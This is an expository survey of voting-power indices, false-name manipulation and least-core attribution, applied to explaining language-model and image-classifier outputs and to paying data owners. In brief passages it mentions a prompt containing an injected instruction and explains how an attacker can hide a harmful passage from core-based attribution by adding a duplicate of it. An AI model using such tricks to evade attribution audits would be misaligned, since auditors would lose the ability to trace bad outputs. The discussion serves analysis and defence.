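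In the voting game [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], a proposal needs five votes to pass, and one voter has two votes while the other four have one each. Only five of the 32 coalitions win, and all of them include the voter with two votes. This voter can therefore block every proposal that would otherwise pass, but can rescue only 5 of the 27 that would otherwise fail. The voter's Banzhaf measure, 5/16, does not distinguish between the power to block and the power to rescue.

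### Influence or a share of the prize

Felsenthal and Machover trace many of the disputes in this literature to two different meanings of "power". One is influence over whether a proposal passes. The other is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide, such as the offices available to a governing coalition. They consider the raw Banzhaf value the right measure of influence and the Shapley–Shubik index the most reasonable candidate for shares of a prize.

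When three voters have one vote each, each voter's Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3 under both unanimity and simple majority, because interchangeable voters get equal shares. Each voter's raw Banzhaf value is 1/4 under unanimity and 1/2 under simple majority, because a single vote decides the outcome twice as often under majority rule. The normalized Banzhaf index is 1/3 under both rules, so it does not show this change.

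Normalizing can reverse the direction of a change in a voter's measured power. In the game [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], the first voter has a raw Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a normalized index of 1/3. If the fourth voter receives one vote, the first voter's raw value rises to 3/8, because any three of the four can now pass a proposal. The first voter's normalized index falls to 1/4, because the fourth voter has also gained power. Felsenthal and Machover therefore advise against using the normalized index to compare a voter's power under different rules.

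Felsenthal and Machover are not fully satisfied with the Shapley–Shubik index either. It is supposed to predict the result of bargaining, but there is no generally accepted theory of how more than two people bargain over a prize. The axioms fill this gap by assumption, and Felsenthal and Machover suspect that the idea of power as a share of a prize may have no consistent mathematical form.

The same distinction applies to the uses of attribution. Data owners dividing a payment are sharing a prize, while an investigator looking for the passage behind a bad output is studying influence. Changing the model or prompt is like changing the voting rule. If a passage's share of a fixed total rises after such a change, the investigator cannot tell from the shares whether that passage became more influential or the others became less so.

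### Coin tosses and real voters

Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that both measures are probabilities of being pivotal, under different assumptions about how people vote. Suppose each voter has some unknown probability of voting yes. If each voter's probability is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a voter's chance of being pivotal equals the raw Banzhaf value. If a single draw from that distribution applies to everyone, the chance equals the Shapley–Shubik index. The common draw could represent a proposal's general appeal, which moves all voters in the same direction.

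In a body of 101 equal voters with majority rule, a voter is pivotal if the other 100 split 50 to 50. With independent draws, each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no, so the probability of an even split is about 8 percent. With a common draw, every number of yes votes from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the probability is 1/101, or about 1 percent. Felsenthal and Machover object that the common draw assumes voters behave like clones, and that the resulting measure therefore depends on more than the voting rule.

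Critics make a similar complaint about the raw Banzhaf value's assumption that people vote as if by independent coin tosses. Even a slight lean in public opinion changes the result enormously. With about a million voters, the chance of an even split is roughly 1 in 1,250 if each votes yes with probability 0.5, but about 1 in 10^90 if the probability is 0.51.

Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi used election results from the United States and Europe to test the assumption that votes behave like independent coin tosses. Under this assumption, one vote's chance of being decisive falls in proportion to 1/√n as the number of voters, n, grows. They found that it falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, because large elections are close less often than the assumption implies. If so, Penrose's square-root rule gives large countries too little weight, and power proportional to population would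 give citizens more equal influence. The 1/n pattern also arises when all voters share a single randomly drawn probability p of voting yes, so on this point real elections look more like Straffin's account of Shapley–Shubik than his account of Banzhaf.

American courts disagreed about Banzhaf's measure. New York's highest court accepted his approach in 1967 and asked counties that wanted weighted voting to submit computer calculations of each legislator's power. The US Supreme Court considered Banzhaf's mathematics in *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971) and found it too theoretical because it left out political factors that affect how people vote. The court again declined to rely on the measure in *Board of Estimate v. Morris* (1989). A court ruled in 1968 that Nassau County's system was unfair to Hempstead, which had most of the population but not most of the weighted vote. Lawsuits continued for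 about 25 years, until the county gave up weighted voting.

Felsenthal and Machover reply that the measure describes the power a voting rule grants and is not meant to predict what particular voters will do. Similarly, equality before the law gives people the same rights without making them equally successful. People designing a constitution do not know which issues and alliances will arise, so it is reasonable to treat all combinations of votes as equally likely. The resulting figure is also a baseline for measuring the effects of alliances and shared interests.

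This reply works well for Luxembourg, whose vote could not matter under the 1958 rule however the other members voted. It works less well for the square-root rule, which is meant to equalize the influence of millions of citizens. If large electorates regularly split less evenly than coin tosses would, a designer who ignores this will miss that goal.

### Splitting one voter into two

*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies what happens when a player divides its votes among several identities. A political party might do this by splitting in two before an election, and a person can do it online by opening several accounts. In one example, the game [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], five votes are needed to win, and one voter has two votes while the other four have one each. If the large voter splits into two voters with one vote each, there are six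 equal voters, and any five of them win.

Before the split, the large voter is pivotal when at least three of the four small voters are present. In a random arrival order, this happens when the large voter arrives fourth or fifth out of five, which has a probability of 2/5. Of the 16 coalitions of small voters, five have at least three members, so the large voter's raw Banzhaf value is 5/16. Each small voter's raw value is 3/16. The five raw values add up to 17/16, so the large voter's normalized index is 5/17.

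After the split, the fifth of the six voters to arrive is pivotal, and that voter is one of the two false names in a third of all orders. Each false name is pivotal when exactly four of the other five voters are present, so its raw Banzhaf value is 5/32.

| | Before the split | Each false name | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | 2/5 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Normalized Banzhaf index | 5/17 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
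| Raw Banzhaf value | 5/16 | 5/32 | 5/16 |

The same split therefore lowers one total, raises another and leaves the third unchanged. The raw total stays the same because the raw Banzhaf value is 2-efficient. The normalized index rises only because the split reduces the four small voters' combined raw value from 12/16 to 10/16, so the manipulator collects a larger share of the payments without gaining any influence.

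Other weighted Banzhaf values do not have this protection. If each other player is present with probability p, the large voter scores 4p³ − 3p⁴ before the split, and the two names together score 10p⁴ − 10p⁵ afterward. These totals are equal at p = 0.5 and p = 0.8. Splitting raises the total between these values and lowers it below 0.5 and above 0.8. At p = 1, which is leave-one-out, the total falls from 1 to 0.

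Rey and Rothe (2018) emphasize in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* that the neutrality of the raw Banzhaf value is also limited to splits into two names. Consider a voter with three votes in a game where two votes are enough to win. This voter alone decides the outcome and scores 1. Splitting into names with one and two votes gives scores of 0 and 1, so the total is still 1. If the name with two votes splits again, its two parts score 1/2 each, but the remaining name's score rises from 0 to 1/2 because it can now affect the outcome. The total is then 3/2.

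### What a manipulator can gain or lose

A small change in the quota can determine whether a voter gains influence by splitting. In each of the three games below, three voters have two votes each, and one of them splits into two voters with one vote each. The entries show that voter's total influence before and after the split.

| Quota | Shapley–Shubik index | Normalized Banzhaf index | Raw Banzhaf value |
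|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/3 → 1/6 | 1/3 → 1/4 | 1/4 → 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 → 1/3 | 1/3 → 1/3 | 1/2 → 1/2 |

With a quota of 6, every voter must agree, so each identity gets an equal share and a voter gains a larger total share by adding an identity. With a quota of 5, the two large voters need only one of the two small ones, so each false name makes the other unnecessary. In a random arrival order, a small voter is pivotal only when it arrives third and the other small voter arrives last.

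Aziz and colleagues prove limits on these effects for splits into two names. In a game that has n players before the split, the Shapley–Shubik total can grow by a factor of at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2, and can shrink to no less than 2/(n + 1) of its original value. For n = 3, the games with quotas of 6 and 5 reach these limits, respectively.

A voter who splits into two can at most double its normalized Banzhaf index. Games like the one with weights 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 come close to this limit when there are many players. With 100 players and a quota of 100, splitting raises the two-vote voter's combined normalized Banzhaf index from about 0.0102 to 0.0198, but slightly lowers its combined Shapley–Shubik index, from 0.0200 to 0.0198.

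Losses from splitting can be much larger. In a game with 100 players, suppose one voter has 200 votes, the others have one each, and the quota is 150. The large voter is a dictator with a normalized Banzhaf index of 1. If it splits into two voters with 100 votes each, their combined normalized index is only about 0.2. Their raw Banzhaf total is still 1, but the 99 small voters, who previously had no influence, now sometimes decide the outcome when the two large voters disagree.

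### Why hard problems give weak protection

A manipulator therefore has to know whether a split will help. Aziz and colleagues prove that answering this question is NP-hard for both indices, so no known algorithm answers it quickly in every case, and researchers believe none exists. The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same sum. For the normalized Banzhaf index, each number is multiplied by eight to give one voter's weight. One additional voter has two votes, and the quota is two more than half of the other voters' total.

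If the other voters can be divided into two groups with equal votes, some coalition is exactly two votes short of winning, so the voter with two votes is sometimes pivotal and gains by splitting. If they can't, every coalition of the other voters is at least four votes away from half their total, so the small voter is never pivotal and cannot gain by splitting. Anyone who could always recognize a profitable split could therefore solve the partition problem.

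Rey and Rothe show that the problem is even harder for the Shapley–Shubik index with any fixed number of names that is at least two, and for the raw Banzhaf value when that number is at least three. In these cases, it is complete for the class PP, which includes problems such as comparing how many solutions two puzzles have. Complexity theorists consider PP much larger than NP.

These theorems describe the worst case, and the difficult cases have very large weights, so they are weak evidence about typical games. With moderate weights, dynamic programming can compute the exact indices by counting the coalitions of each size and total weight. When exact calculation takes too long, random sampling is another option. A manipulator can often test possible splits with the same method used to compute the scores, and needs only a split that raises their combined score, not the best one.

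Aziz and colleagues tested how often a player can gain power by splitting its weight between two players. They generated random games with 5 to 24 players, drawing the weights from normal distributions with a mean of 200 and the quota uniformly between zero and the total weight. Their program tried every split of one player into two whole-number weights and estimated the resulting indices by sampling. It found a split that raised the player's combined index in over 95.5 percent of games for the Shapley–Shubik index and over 92.5 percent for the normalized Banzhaf index.

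Most individual splits were harmful, however. Fewer than 40 percent raised the Shapley–Shubik total, and fewer than 45 percent raised the normalized Banzhaf total. A player will usually lose by splitting blindly, but can nearly always find a way to gain by simulating the game. The experiment counted any increase above about 0.002 as profitable, so its success rates don't measure how much money a typical manipulator could make. They also depend on how the program drew its quotas and weights.

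### Buying another player's votes

Players can also manipulate a game by combining. In the game [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], the largest voter has a normalized Banzhaf index of 33/69, or about 0.478. If this voter takes over one of the single votes, it has seven votes, but its index falls to 17/36, or about 0.472. Its raw Banzhaf value rises from 33/64 to 34/64, so its influence has increased even though its share of everyone's combined influence has fallen.

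In 1995, Felsenthal and Machover concluded from this paradox that the normalized index was not a reasonable measure of power. They recommended the Shapley–Shubik index instead, which never falls when a voter annexes another. They reversed their position three years later, after distinguishing influence from shares of a prize. They then argued that the paradox came from misreading a relative number, since the annexing voter's absolute influence does not fall.

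Aziz and colleagues found a related paradox in which annexing a smaller voter is better than annexing a larger one. In the game [9; 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], the first voter's normalized index is 0.400 after annexing the other voter with three votes, but 0.412 after annexing the voter with two. The order is reversed for the raw Banzhaf values, which are 8/16 and 7/16. Aziz and Paterson (2009), in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*, acknowledge that using Banzhaf indices as payments treats power as a prize. Even if the paradox is harmless when the index only measures influence, it is a defect in a payment scheme, because it rewards a voter for annexing the voter who adds less power.

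### From voters to passages and training data

A player's number of votes corresponds loosely to the size of a dataset or the length of a passage, and none of these reliably indicates influence. However, the extreme results for Luxembourg and Nassau County depend on a threshold. A value function that records only whether a model gave a certain answer has a similar threshold. One that measures the answer's probability can also register changes too small to alter the answer, so fewer players should score exactly zero.

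The objection about coin tosses has less force in a removal experiment. Legislators decide for themselves how to vote, but the researcher decides which passages to keep and can make those choices independent. The objection matters again when someone uses the score to predict ordinary use. For example, if a search tool always retrieves passages A and B of the height example together, deleting A alone never changes an answer in practice, even though A's raw Banzhaf value is 1/4.

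Some results about false names also hold outside voting. A contributor who splits one dataset between two accounts cannot change the raw Banzhaf total if v depends only on the combined data and the two accounts replace one original player. The proofs of the numerical limits on gains and losses, however, rely on votes that add up to a quota and on an additional supporter never turning victory into defeat. Harmful training examples violate the second condition, so the guarantee that a split can at most double a score does not extend to them.

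Coleman's two measures apply directly to tracing a model's output. In the height example, three of the eight coalitions of passages lead to the answer "Alice". Passage C is necessary in all three and passage A in only one, so C's power to prevent the answer is 1 and A's is 1/3. Among the five coalitions that don't lead to it, adding C would produce the answer in three and adding A in one, so C's power to initiate it is 3/5 and A's is 1/5. An investigator who already has a bad output is interested in prevention, while someone who worries about what a new passage could trigger is interested in initiation. C's power is three times A's on both measures, so normalizing would erase the difference between the measures.

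## The core and the least core as alternatives to averaging

The Shapley value, the Banzhaf values and leave-one-out each summarize a player's own marginal contributions. The core, another concept from cooperative game theory, instead compares a complete list of scores with what every coalition could achieve by itself. Write x(S) for the sum of the scores in coalition S, and suppose that the empty coalition is worth zero. A list is in the core if it meets two conditions:

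x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S

If the scores are payments and some coalition S receives less than v(S), its members would do better to leave and work on their own. Economists call a list of payments stable when no coalition would gain by leaving.

In the height example, passages A and C produce the answer together, so x_A + x_C must be at least 1. The total is also 1, which leaves nothing for B. The same argument with B and C leaves nothing for A. The only list in the core is therefore (0, 0, 1), the same as the leave-one-out scores, and C's owner would collect the full $60. This makes sense in a market because A's and B's owners sell the same sentence, so if one of them asks for money, C's owner can turn to the other. If A's and B's owners merge, C's owner needs them as much as they need C's owner, and the core contains every division of the $60 between the two sides.

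The core can also be empty. In the prompt about a television season, the honest passage and the injected instruction were each enough to produce the date. A core allocation would have to give each a score of at least 1, but the scores must sum to 1. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) points out that when v is always 0 or 1, the core is nonempty only if some player belongs to every winning coalition. Passage C is such a player, but the Nassau County board with a quota of 16 had none, so the core of that game is empty.

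### The least core and the nucleolus

The least core lets every coalition fall short of its value by up to ε, and makes ε as small as possible. This is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear:

minimize ε ≥ 0, subject to x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every S

The slack, written ε*, is the smallest possible ε. In the television example, each passage must receive at least 1 − ε, so ε* is 1/2 and each passage scores 1/2.

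The program has a constraint for every coalition, or about a million for 20 players. Some games need far fewer. Harris and colleagues show that if v is always 0 or 1 and adding players never lowers it, it is enough to check the winning coalitions that have no spare members. The height example has two of these, {A, C} and {B, C}.

Several lists often reach the same slack, so an analyst needs a rule for choosing one. For example, if the prompt contains only A and C, any division without negative scores is in the core. The egalitarian least core is the list among these with the smallest sum of squared scores. The nucleolus first minimizes the largest shortfall, then the second largest, and so on until only one list is left.

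### Leave-one-out as a ceiling

One of the constraints concerns the coalition of everyone except player i. It must receive at least v(N ∖ {i}) − ε*, and player i gets what remains of the total:

x_i = v(N) − x(N ∖ {i}) ≤ v(N) − v(N ∖ {i}) + ε* = leave-one-out(i) + ε*

No player's least-core score can exceed its leave-one-out score by more than the slack, ε*. The constraint on player i alone gives a lower bound, x_i ≥ v({i}) − ε*. Both bounds also hold for the combined score of any group, with the group in place of the player.

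If removing an input from the full set would raise v by more than ε*, the ceiling makes that input's least-core score negative. A semivalue can still give the input a positive score, unless it puts all its weight on the full set, because gains in smaller coalitions can outweigh the harm to the full set. The least-core score can also be positive if that harm is smaller than ε*.

If deleting an input loses nothing, its score is at most the slack, ε*. In the height example the slack is zero, so both copies score zero. An attacker whose passage works only together with C can therefore hide it from the core by adding a copy, just as with leave-one-out. In the television example the slack is 1/2, and both passages receive credit. Whether the least core gives credit to a redundant culprit therefore depends on whether the output also needs an input that has no substitute.

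The ceiling is too high to be useful for redundant training data. Suppose any half of a dataset trains a model as good as the whole. If we split the data into two halves, each is worth the full value, but their credits must sum to that value, so the slack is at least half of it. An example whose deletion changes nothing could then receive half the total without exceeding its ceiling.

The same limits show that the core is almost always empty for data with diminishing returns. In a submodular game, a player's value alone is at least as large as the value it adds when it joins all the others. A core score must be at least the value alone and at most the value added. Both conditions can hold only if the two values are equal, which means the player adds the same amount to every coalition it joins.

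### Harm that averages can hide

*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives a six-player game that shows where the least core differs most from averaging. Four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to any coalition, and two distractors add 5 each. A coalition also earns a bonus of 60 if it contains all four useful players and neither distractor. The four useful players are therefore worth 100 together, but the full set of six is worth only 50. The leave-one-out column below is calculated from these values.

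| | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Least core, solver's choice | Egalitarian least core | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful 2 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful 3 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful 4 | 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 | 5 | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |
| Largest shortfall | 60 | 56 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

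The Shapley value is positive for both distractors because each of them helps every coalition except the one made up of only the four useful players. The raw Banzhaf value is also positive, at about 3.1. In the least core, two constraints determine the distractors' combined score. The two distractors are worth 10 by themselves, so together they must receive at least 10 − ε. Removing both from the full set raises v by 50, so together they can receive at most −50 + ε. Both limits can hold only if ε is at least 30, and at ε = 30 the combined score must be −20.

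Leave-one-out also misses the harm, because when one distractor is deleted, the other still blocks the bonus. Deleting both reveals a harm of 50, but the analyst has to think of testing them together.

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026), by the same three researchers, turns this pattern into a theory of image classifiers. The players are patches of an image, and v is the classifier's logit for one class, the raw score before conversion to a probability. A group of patches D is a contextual distractor of strength γ if adding it to the rest of the image lowers this logit by at least γ, which means that D's leave-one-out score as a group is −γ or less.

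Their theorem compares any semivalue of D with its score in any least-core list, counting D as one player in the semivalue. Written in terms of leave-one-out, the main inequality is:

semivalue(D) − x(D) ≥ semivalue(D) − leave-one-out(D) − ε*

This is the ceiling rearranged, so it holds for any group in any game. The paper adds the assumption that D's average marginal contribution never rises as the surrounding context grows from no patches to all of them. Suppose this average is also above β for contexts of up to k patches. Then the gap between the semivalue and the least-core score is at least (β + γ) times the semivalue's weight on those contexts, minus ε*. Under the paper's assumption, moving weight toward larger contexts can only lower the semivalue and reduce any excess over the least-core score.

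In the six-player game, the distractors contribute 10 to every context except the full set of useful players, where they contribute −50. If they count as one player, the Shapley value puts 4/5 of its weight on the smaller contexts and gives the distractors −2. The least core gives them −20, and the gap of 18 is the theorem's minimum, 60 × 4/5 − 30. Grouping the distractors is enough to change their combined Shapley score from 6 to −2.

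### Markers, flames and flags

To test the theory, Nagarajan and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, to recognize dogs, cats and birds. They put a red marker on every dog image and on 30 percent of the cat images, so that the classifiers would associate it with dogs. They divided marked cat images into 64 patches each and measured the logit for "cat" with different patches blacked out.

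For each classifier, they kept 100 images in which the marker helped in weak contexts, where little else pointed to a cat, and hurt in strong ones. For ViT-B/16, the marker raised the logit by an average of 0.917 in the weakest fifth of contexts and lowered it by an average of 1.331 in the strongest fifth. The table gives the average score of a patch that the marker mostly or substantially covers.

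| | Least core | Shapley value | Raw Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.041 | 0.220 | 0.076 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.221 | 0.419 | 0.355 |

The least core gives the marker less credit in both cases, but the average least-core score for ResNet-50 is still slightly positive. The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of semivalue. With the marker as one player, the weighted Banzhaf value for ResNet-50 exceeds the least-core score by 0.457 at p = 0.2 and by 0.091 at p = 0.5, and falls below it by 0.145 at p = 0.8. For ViT-B/16, the difference changes sign between p = 0.65 and p = 0.8. An average over fairly complete images can therefore give the marker as little credit as the least core does.

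The second experiment uses Salient ImageNet, photographs with marked regions that human annotators labeled as part of the main object or not. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for regions outside the main object that usually helped in weak contexts and usually hurt in strong ones. They found 354 for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16. For ResNet-50, these regions had an average Shapley score of 2.338 and an average egalitarian least-core score of 1.262. For ViT-B/16, the averages were 2.177 and 1.645. The Shapley score was higher for more than 80 percent of the regions. Among 200 control regions per classifier that lacked this reversal, the least-core score was higher on average.

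In a photograph of a stove, adding the flames to one strong context lowered the logit for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80. The flames' Shapley score was 3.60 and their least-core score was 0.85. For a flag on a flagpole, the Shapley score was 3.76 and the least-core score was 1.77. The least core gives both regions less credit, but all four scores are positive, so the signs don't mark either region as harmful under either method.

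The computed scores also don't test the theorem directly. The linear programs used sampled coalitions that included each patch with probability 1/2. With 64 patches, a sample has a 1 in 2^64 chance of containing every patch except the marker. The constraint the theorem relies on was therefore almost certainly missing, although including it would take only one more run of the classifier.

### What leave-one-out would have found

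Kera and colleagues repeated the marker test with ResNet-50 on 100 cat images, without selecting them by the marker's effect. Removing the marker's patches raised the logit for "cat" in 74 images. The least core gave the marker a negative score in 57 of those 74, and the Shapley value did so in 28. Leave-one-out gives a negative score in all 74 by definition. For someone who already suspects a particular region, it is a more direct test and takes less computation, needing two runs of the classifier per image instead of 6,400 sampled coalitions.

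The least core could be more useful when nobody knows which inputs to group, as in the six-player game. Kera and colleagues tested this on 60 artificial games with two or three distractors of different strengths. When the program included every coalition, the egalitarian least core ranked all the distractors below all the other players. The Shapley value often failed to do this, though it always ordered the distractors correctly by harm.

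The comparison omits leave-one-out, but its scores can be calculated from the formula for the games. In the 30 games with ten players, leave-one-out gives both distractors negative scores and orders them correctly, using measurements of only 11 coalitions. In the 30 games with fourteen players, it gives a negative score only to the most harmful of the three distractors. The effects of the other two overlap too much for deleting either one to restore the bonus. The least core therefore has an advantage when several harmful inputs mask one another, but the photograph experiments start from known regions and don't test for this advantage.

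### The case for paying data owners

The least core was first used in machine learning to set payments for data. In *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, Yan and Procaccia (2021) argued that data vendors can refuse to take part, so payments should give no group of them a reason to leave. They also cited behavioral research in which the core was better than the Shapley value at predicting how people divide money in markets.

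The egalitarian least core satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, but not linearity. Yan and Procaccia considered this a minor loss because an analyst can define v on the whole test set instead of adding up scores for individual questions. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* later proved that the egalitarian least core is consistent and monotone.

Their experiments ranked training examples and measured a model's accuracy after removing the best or worst of them. With 5,000 to 50,000 measured coalitions, the least core did somewhat better than two methods of estimating Shapley values. But one of those methods needed 2.17 million measurements to converge on the synthetic dataset, so the result is better evidence about how the methods perform with few measurements than about which concept ranks data better.

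Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core* repeated the study and found an advantage only in identifying the most valuable examples. Leave-one-out did about as well as the game-theoretic methods on the synthetic data. They also found that the original code did not allow negative payments, although the published method does.

The least core is weak at finding mislabeled examples. Kera and colleagues tested this on emails with 20 percent of the training labels flipped, using average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Estimated Shapley values scored 0.456, two versions of the least core scored about 0.27, and a random ranking scored 0.211. A wrong label tends to do harm in many different training sets, so an average such as the Shapley value is well suited to finding it.

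### Selecting a list and sampling coalitions

The program does not determine a unique set of least-core scores, so anyone who reports one set has chosen it. In the six-player game, either distractor can receive any score from −25 to 5, as long as the two scores add up to −20. An analyst who wanted to make one of them look harmless could publish a valid set in which its score is positive. The parties to an audit should therefore agree beforehand on a rule for selecting the scores.

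The usual rule, the smallest sum of squares, gives all four useful players 17.5 and so hides the differences between them. The nucleolus preserves those differences but takes much longer to compute. Kera and colleagues propose the entropic least core, which replaces the largest shortfall with a smooth approximation:

η × log Σ_S exp[(v(S) − x(S)) / η]

For any positive η, exactly one list minimizes this expression, and that list approaches the nucleolus as η shrinks to zero. On a dataset with 16 input features as players, the approximation took 5 seconds, while the runs of the exact method that finished within an hour averaged 36 minutes. Both methods still need the value of every coalition, which is impossible to compute for 64 patches or for thousands of training examples. In the marker test, where all the least-core methods used sampled coalitions, the choice of rule made almost no difference.

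Sampling coalitions makes larger problems feasible. Yan and Procaccia proved that sampling a number of coalitions roughly proportional to the number of players is enough to satisfy all but a small fraction δ of the least core's constraints, with high probability. They also proved that a similar approximation to the nucleolus can require exponentially many samples. But the least-core guarantee doesn't limit which constraints fail, and these may include the only one in which a rare harm shows up.

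Kera and colleagues demonstrate the danger with games in which the bonus again requires all the useful players and no distractor. With 16 players, only one of 65,534 coalitions earns the bonus. The egalitarian least core identified the distractors perfectly when computed from all the coalitions, but its average precision dropped to 0.096 when computed from a random tenth of the coalitions. An allocation could satisfy more than 99.99 percent of the constraints and still not reflect the harm the distractors do.

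Sampling can also give credit to irrelevant inputs. Harris and colleagues asked a language model questions with 32 documents as the players, and set v to 1 if the model answered correctly. Random coalitions often contained irrelevant documents alongside useful ones, and the program could satisfy the constraint for such a coalition by giving credit to either kind. As a result, 72 percent of the irrelevant documents received credit. An alternative method starts with a few constraints, searches for coalitions that receive too little credit under them, and adds constraints for those coalitions. When a language model proposed the coalitions, at most 2 percent of irrelevant documents received credit, but up to 47 percent of documents that contained the answer received none.

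### Stability for inputs that cannot leave

Stability has a literal meaning when a search tool pays news publishers, because they can withdraw their articles. But publishers deciding whether to withdraw would compare the payment on offer with what they could earn elsewhere, while v(S) measures how well the tool would work with only the articles in S. The core therefore prevents withdrawals only to the extent that v(S) matches what the publishers in S could earn elsewhere.

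Image patches, attention heads and single training examples cannot choose to leave a coalition, so the economic argument fails for them. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado question whether stability matters in machine learning at all. But the constraints still have a mathematical meaning. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* interprets the least core as an approximation of v by a sum of individual scores. When the leave-one-out ceiling is applied to groups, the combined score of any group exceeds the loss from deleting it by at most ε*.

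This guarantee helps an auditor avoid exaggerating anyone's influence, provided that the slack is small and the program includes the relevant coalitions. It protects much less against understating influence. In the height example, A and B both score zero, although the answer depends on having one of them.

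## Theorems and tests on split identities and copied inputs

Passages A and B of the height example score zero in the core because each can replace the other. Someone with a stake in the scores can deliberately create such a duplicate at almost no cost. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) lists cheap replication among the properties that distinguish data from land, labor and capital. They can also split one useful input into parts and register each as a separate player. Copying adds an unneeded player, whereas splitting can produce several players that are all indispensable. The two tactics often move the scores in opposite directions, so a rule that resists one can reward the other.

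### Dividing one player into parts

Burnat and Davidson use a game with two data providers, here called X and Y, whose data are worth 1 together and 0 separately. Each might hold one half of a set of translated sentences. X then splits its data between two accounts, and the model needs the data from both accounts as well as Y's.

| | X before | Each of X's accounts | X's total after |
|---|---|---|---|
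| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Normalized Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 2 |

As with the voters who split in two, 2-efficiency keeps the raw Banzhaf total the same, and normalizing removes this protection.

Burnat and Davidson derive the gain for any semivalue and any number of accounts k. Let ω(n, s) be the weight that the semivalue gives, in a game with n players, to each coalition of s others. Each of X's accounts makes a difference only when all k other players are present, so the split changes X's total by:

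k × ω(k + 1, k) − ω(2, 1)

Under the Shapley value, X's gain from splitting into k accounts is (k − 1)/(2(k + 1)), which is positive for every k above 1 and approaches 1/2 as k grows. Under the raw Banzhaf value, the gain is k/2^k − 1/2, which is zero for two accounts and negative for more. A weighted Banzhaf value gives X a score of p before the split and a total of k × p^k afterward, so splitting into two accounts raises the total whenever p is above 1/2. At p = 0.9, X can raise its total from 0.9 to about 3.5 with nine accounts.

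The same example proves an impossibility theorem. Burnat and Davidson consider all games in which additional data never lower v, and show that no payment rule can meet two conditions in all of them:

- Every account receives exactly its Shapley value in the game that the accounts form.
- No provider can raise its total payment by replacing one account with several.

The conflict remains even if v is always 0 or 1. Since the first condition already determines every payment, the theorem shows only that the Shapley value fails in this one example. But the example also excludes every other efficient and symmetric rule, including the egalitarian least core and the nucleolus. All players in it are interchangeable, so any such rule must give X half of the total before the split and two thirds afterward.

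A registration fee can limit account splitting. If X's and Y's data together earn $60 and the platform pays Shapley values, X's second account brings in another $10, the third $5 and the fourth $3. With a fee of $4 per additional account, X would stop at three accounts.

Splitting can also pay when the data are redundant. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. For a small case, suppose that v depends only on the number of records, and that X owns two records and Y owns one. If X puts its records in separate accounts, its Shapley total changes by:

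[v(3) − 3v(2) + 3v(1) − v(0)] / 6

If one, two and three records raise a model's accuracy by 12, 18 and 21 percentage points, X's total rises from 13.5 to 14. If all three records are necessary, the formula gives the same gain of 1/6 as in the first example. If any two records are enough but one alone is worthless, X loses 1/3. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises the expected total if the records are random draws from one source and the expression in brackets is positive at every dataset size. Economists call this condition prudence. The curve in the example meets it because each record adds half as much as the one before, and real learning curves also tend to flatten.

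Burnat and Davidson measured the effect of splitting with eight providers who each owned 60 artificial examples for training a simple classifier. They defined the manipulation gain as a provider's total payment after the manipulation divided by its payment before. Under the Shapley value, splitting into two, three and four accounts gave gains of 1.37, 1.60 and 1.78. In theory, the gains would be 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91 if all eight providers were indispensable. Splitting was therefore profitable in this task, but much less so than in the game behind the theorem.

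### Copying one player

Han and colleagues study a player i who adds k exact copies of itself. They assume a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already contains i or another copy. They also assume the game is submodular, so i adds less as the coalition grows. Under these conditions, copying never lowers the combined Shapley value of i and its copies.

Their example has three players. Player i adds 3 to the empty coalition, 2 on average to one other player and 1 to both. After i makes one copy, the total for the two identities is still a weighted average of these three numbers, but the Shapley weights have changed:

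| Other original players present | i's average contribution | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 → 1/3 | 1/2 → 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 → 1/6 | 1/4 → 1/4 |
| Total score | | 2 → 7/3 | 2 → 2 |

The shift comes from the order in which players arrive. Only the first copy to arrive adds value, and with more copies the first one tends to arrive earlier, when it adds more value in a submodular game. As the number of copies grows, one of them almost always arrives before every player that isn't a copy, so the Shapley total approaches v({i}), which is 3 here.

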